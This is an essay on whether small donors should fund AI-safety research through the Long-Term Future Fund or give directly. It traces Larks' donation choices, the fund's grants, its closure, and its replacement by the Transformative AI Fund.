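Suppose a researcher needs $30,000 for a year's work and interested donors have about $2,000 each. Fifteen of them have to hear of the researcher and agree to help. If each reads the researcher's earlier work for five hours, that takes 75 hours in total, and the first few gifts are of little use if the other donors drop out. A fund manager who already knows the area might need ten hours and can pay the whole sum at once. But the donors lose the benefit of fifteen separate opinions, since only one or two people assess the grant.

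Giving through a fund also fits Larks' rule that insiders should fund new projects first, because small donors can pay for early work while someone better informed chooses the projects. Gaensbauer compared the LTFF to an index fund, and a commenter asked whether he meant a venture capital fund or an angel investor, who backs companies when they are just starting. The commenter's comparison was better, because the LTFF's managers picked projects one at a time, while an index fund buys everything on a list.

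In 2018 Larks planned to give money directly to individual researchers after they had done useful work, with no application process or conditions. Donors who give this way don't have to guess who will succeed, but researchers need another source of income while they do the work. Larks didn't mention the plan in later donation decisions. In 2019 Larks instead wanted more grants for doctoral students, but knew of few ways for individual donors to support them. The fund soon made such grants, including its largest of 2020.

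Gaensbauer judged that other donors would have missed 20 of 23 grants, which is some evidence of this kind of access. But he inferred this from the type of recipient, and a small donor could find some small projects without help. AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run programme that introduced people to safety research, had $28,851 at the end of 2020 and hoped to spend about $53,000 the next year. A dozen donors giving $2,000 each could have covered almost the whole gap. The fund was most useful for reaching individuals and unadvertised projects.

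### The "tax" on delegating

A donor who uses a fund still has to evaluate the evaluators, as Larks jokingly conceded. Larks also worried that each link in a chain of donations reduces the donor's control, but thought this only a weak argument against delegating. The 2019 review mentioned Issa Rice's map of the community's donations, in which the longest chain of people and organisations giving to one another had six links.

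By 2021 one of these chains of grants had become circular. BERI had provided about $2 million to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the LTFF $2.1 million in 2021, and the LTFF gave BERI $250,000. A donor to any of the three would have had trouble saying what their gift had paid for, though there is nothing improper about the arrangement, and BERI's original money had come from Jaan Tallinn anyway.

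Larks objected more strongly to the fund's grants to large organisations. Many donors can judge an organisation that publicly asks for money, and Larks thought they gave to the LTFF to reach smaller projects. When the managers chose large organisations that a donor wouldn't have chosen, the donor in effect paid a mild "tax". Grants to large organisations made up over a quarter of the money in 2019 and over a third in 2020, even though the managers wrote in September 2020 that they meant to keep focusing on individuals and small projects. Larks found this a bit disappointing but admitted that some of the organisations were not very large.

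Larks, for example, had stopped giving to MIRI over its secrecy, but the fund gave MIRI $100,000 of the roughly $1.5 million it granted in 2020. A donor who had stopped for the same reason and gave $1,000 to the fund instead would, on average, have sent about $67 of it to MIRI.

A commenter on the 2020 review called Larks' point reasonable and said the fund's managers seemed to agree that their comparative advantage was in funding individuals and smaller projects. But the commenter would not feel taxed if the managers decided that an established organisation could use the money best, as long as a meaningful fraction still went to projects the commenter would never have heard of.

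The reader gave to the fund for the managers' judgement, which a ban on large organisations would only restrict. In a round with few good applications, a ban would also force the managers to fund weak projects or leave money idle, which donors had complained about in 2018. Larks, by contrast, mainly wanted access to small projects, and was already choosing large organisations without help.

Even a donor like Larks loses fairly little when the fund gives to large organisations. If a third of the fund's money goes to them, a donor has to give $1,500 to put $1,000 into small projects. If the managers' choices for the other $500 do 80% as much good per dollar as the donor's own choices would have done, the donor loses the equivalent of $100, or about 7% of the gift. Larks repeated the objection in 2021 but still gave to the fund.

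### How much better the fund has to be

As an illustration, take a donor who agrees with 85% of the fund's spending, as Larks did in 2021, but thinks the rest worthless. Let *d* be the good done by a dollar given directly, and *g* the good done by a dollar in the grants the donor agrees with. The fund breaks even when

0.85 × *g* = *d*, so that *g* / *d* = 1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18

The fund's good grants therefore have to be about 18% better than the donor's direct option.

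Counting the other 15% as worthless is harsh, since a donor can disagree with a grant that still does some good. The required advantage falls to about 9% if those grants do half as much good per dollar as giving directly, and rises if they do harm.

A donor who cares only about AI needs the fund's AI grants to be about one and a half times as good as giving directly. If all the grants that Larks disagreed with were AI grants, the remaining AI grants would need to be about twice as good, because they would make up only 51% of the money.

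Whether the fund could beat a direct donation by even 18% depends on what the donor would otherwise support. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, had about $4.65 million at the end of 2019. That was enough for 2.2 years of spending, well above the eighteen months that Larks considered reasonable, so another $1,000 would probably have gone unspent for some time. Beating that by 18% looks easy. AI Safety Support, which coached people entering the field, was harder to beat because it had an immediate use for more money. It had about $440,000 at the end of 2021 and planned to spend $650,000 the next year.

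### What an extra donation would buy

All these calculations use the fund's average grant, but a new donor pays for the next project the fund would support. Habryka thought in 2020 that marginal opportunities had weakened, and Larks liked some of the applications rejected in May 2021. Both can be right, because the next project may be worse than it used to be and still be worth funding. But an extra donation reaches the rejected projects only if the managers turned them down for lack of money, rather than because they doubted the projects themselves.

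The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $2.1 million donation to the LTFF was its largest of 2021. Its process combined the views of many evaluators, so the donation is a good sign that informed people rated the LTFF highly. It also gave small donors a reason to think the LTFF needed them less, since it equalled about 42% of what the LTFF granted that year. Larks expected more large donors, in particular the FTX Foundation, which planned to give away profits from a cryptocurrency business and had hired Nick Beckstead, the LTFF's first manager, to run it. The business collapsed in November 2022, and by 2023 the LTFF was putting grants on hold for lack of money, so donors who held back in 2021 because they expected others to pay for everything were wrong.

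Larks wanted the fund to have more money than it strictly needed, and in the coded paragraph in 2021 hoped it would be "sufficiently over-funded" for skilled people to make a career out of its grants. If the prospect of running out of money keeps good researchers from starting, a surplus does some good even before anyone spends it. This view conflicts slightly with Larks' dislike of large reserves at other charities, although a fund's surplus can reassure many researchers at once. It also makes those researchers dependent on one funder, and the LTFF proved less secure than Larks hoped. It later delayed grants and then closed.

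Larks also asked the organisations contacted for the 2021 review which organisation, other than themselves, they would most like to see funded. The LTFF was the clear winner, and general advice to fund something that seemed short of money was a distant second. Larks called the result a significant data point in the fund's favour.

The poll is a good idea because people in the field know things about each other's work that a donor can't easily learn. But Larks published no vote counts, and not every organisation was willing to name another. Larks thought the answers probably favoured well-known and socially central organisations, and that organisations with closer ties to Larks were more likely to answer. Some organisations may also have hoped for grants from the LTFF. Larks considered this a minor problem because each could expect only a small share of any extra money. The fund's spending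 supports this, since EA Geneva's grant, the second largest of 2021, was only about 6% of the total.

Some organisations may have named the fund as their second choice because naming a research group would have meant ranking their peers and risking offence. The poll is decent evidence that people in the field respected the fund, but much weaker evidence on whether it was a better choice than BERI, for example.

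### Where Larks gave

At the end of 2018, Larks still preferred "to directly evaluate where to donate" and decided against leaving the choice to the Future of Life Institute, which also made grants. Larks' donation decisions from then on, which were published in encoded form, are decoded below.

| Year | Direct giving | The LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CHAI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, plus a plan to pay individual researchers for past work | No donation |
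| 2019 | CHAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Ought, a non-profit research group | "Some money", for the first time |
| 2020 | A significant donation to CHAI, and probably one to BERI | A donation again |
| 2021 | None named, with BERI the probable second choice | The only choice named |

These statements describe what Larks intended to do and give no amounts, so they don't show how much of Larks' money went through the fund before 2021.

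In 2019 Larks donated to the fund and called this a major difference from previous years. Larks hadn't agreed with all the grants but valued the access to small projects, particularly because many of the best large organisations were already well financed. In 2020 Larks chose the fund again, despite the worry about personnel and the objection to the "tax".

By 2021 the fund had become Larks' only named choice, partly because few of the direct options appealed to Larks. Many of the groups doing the best research were companies or already had the money for their plans, and others disclosed too little for Larks to evaluate them. The Future of Humanity Institute couldn't accept donations for a time because Oxford University had banned it from fundraising. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had recently separated from the institute, had enough money for two to three years and wasn't actively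 seeking more.

A commenter had noticed something similar a year earlier, finding that only four of 17 organisations were publicly asking for donations. The commenter concluded that AI safety wasn't very short of money and recommended BERI. Others disagreed. The head of EA Funds pointed out that the LTFF was looking for money too, and an employee of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied that academic groups were always open to donations. An organisation may indeed have a use for money it hasn't asked for. But a donor with no inside knowledge can't easily tell when it does, so it is reasonable to leave the question to a fund manager.

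### The closure and the new fund

Donors can no longer follow Larks' 2021 choice because the LTFF has stopped taking applications and donations, according to EA Funds' notice on the fund's website, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its managers explained that they believed donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money as intended, so they thought it right to close the fund when they stepped back. Some of them planned to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons.

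EA Funds has started the Transformative AI Fund in place of the LTFF. Lowe Lundin, who leads the new fund, announced its launch on 11 August 2026 (*Transformative AI Fund*, EA Forum, 2026). It focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance, and for now will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. This solves most of the problem for donors who care only about AI, because a third of the LTFF's money went to other work.

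The new fund should also reduce the "tax". It supports individuals, new organisations and existing organisations starting something new. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives a typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000, and grants will rarely exceed $300,000. The LTFF's two largest grants of 2021 were both above $300,000. An established organisation can still apply with a new project, but the fund is much closer to what Larks wanted than the LTFF was in 2020.

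*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* explains that the fund's team is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon reach the field and that too few organisations are ready to use it. If they are right, a donation now could be worth more than the same donation in a few years, because it helps create the organisations that later donors will want to support. The FTX episode is a reason to be cautious about such forecasts. But if the large donors don't arrive, small ones will matter more, so the case for giving early doesn't depend entirely on the team being right.

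The new fund has no track record yet. Giving What We Can explains in *Transformative AI Fund* that its 2023 evaluation of the LTFF doesn't carry over to the new fund, because the managers are new and the remit has changed. It lets donors support the fund through its platform but doesn't recommend it. It does find it encouraging that the LTFF's managers passed roughly $1 million to the fund instead of making the grants themselves. This is a modest sign, since they directed about three times as much elsewhere.

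Donors who want someone else to choose for them have fewer evaluated options than before. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators and would have preferred to complete several evaluations in this area in 2026, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It expects to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund once there are grants to review, most likely in early 2027. A donor who follows Larks' rule about track records would wait until then, or look at what the LTFF's former managers are funding now.
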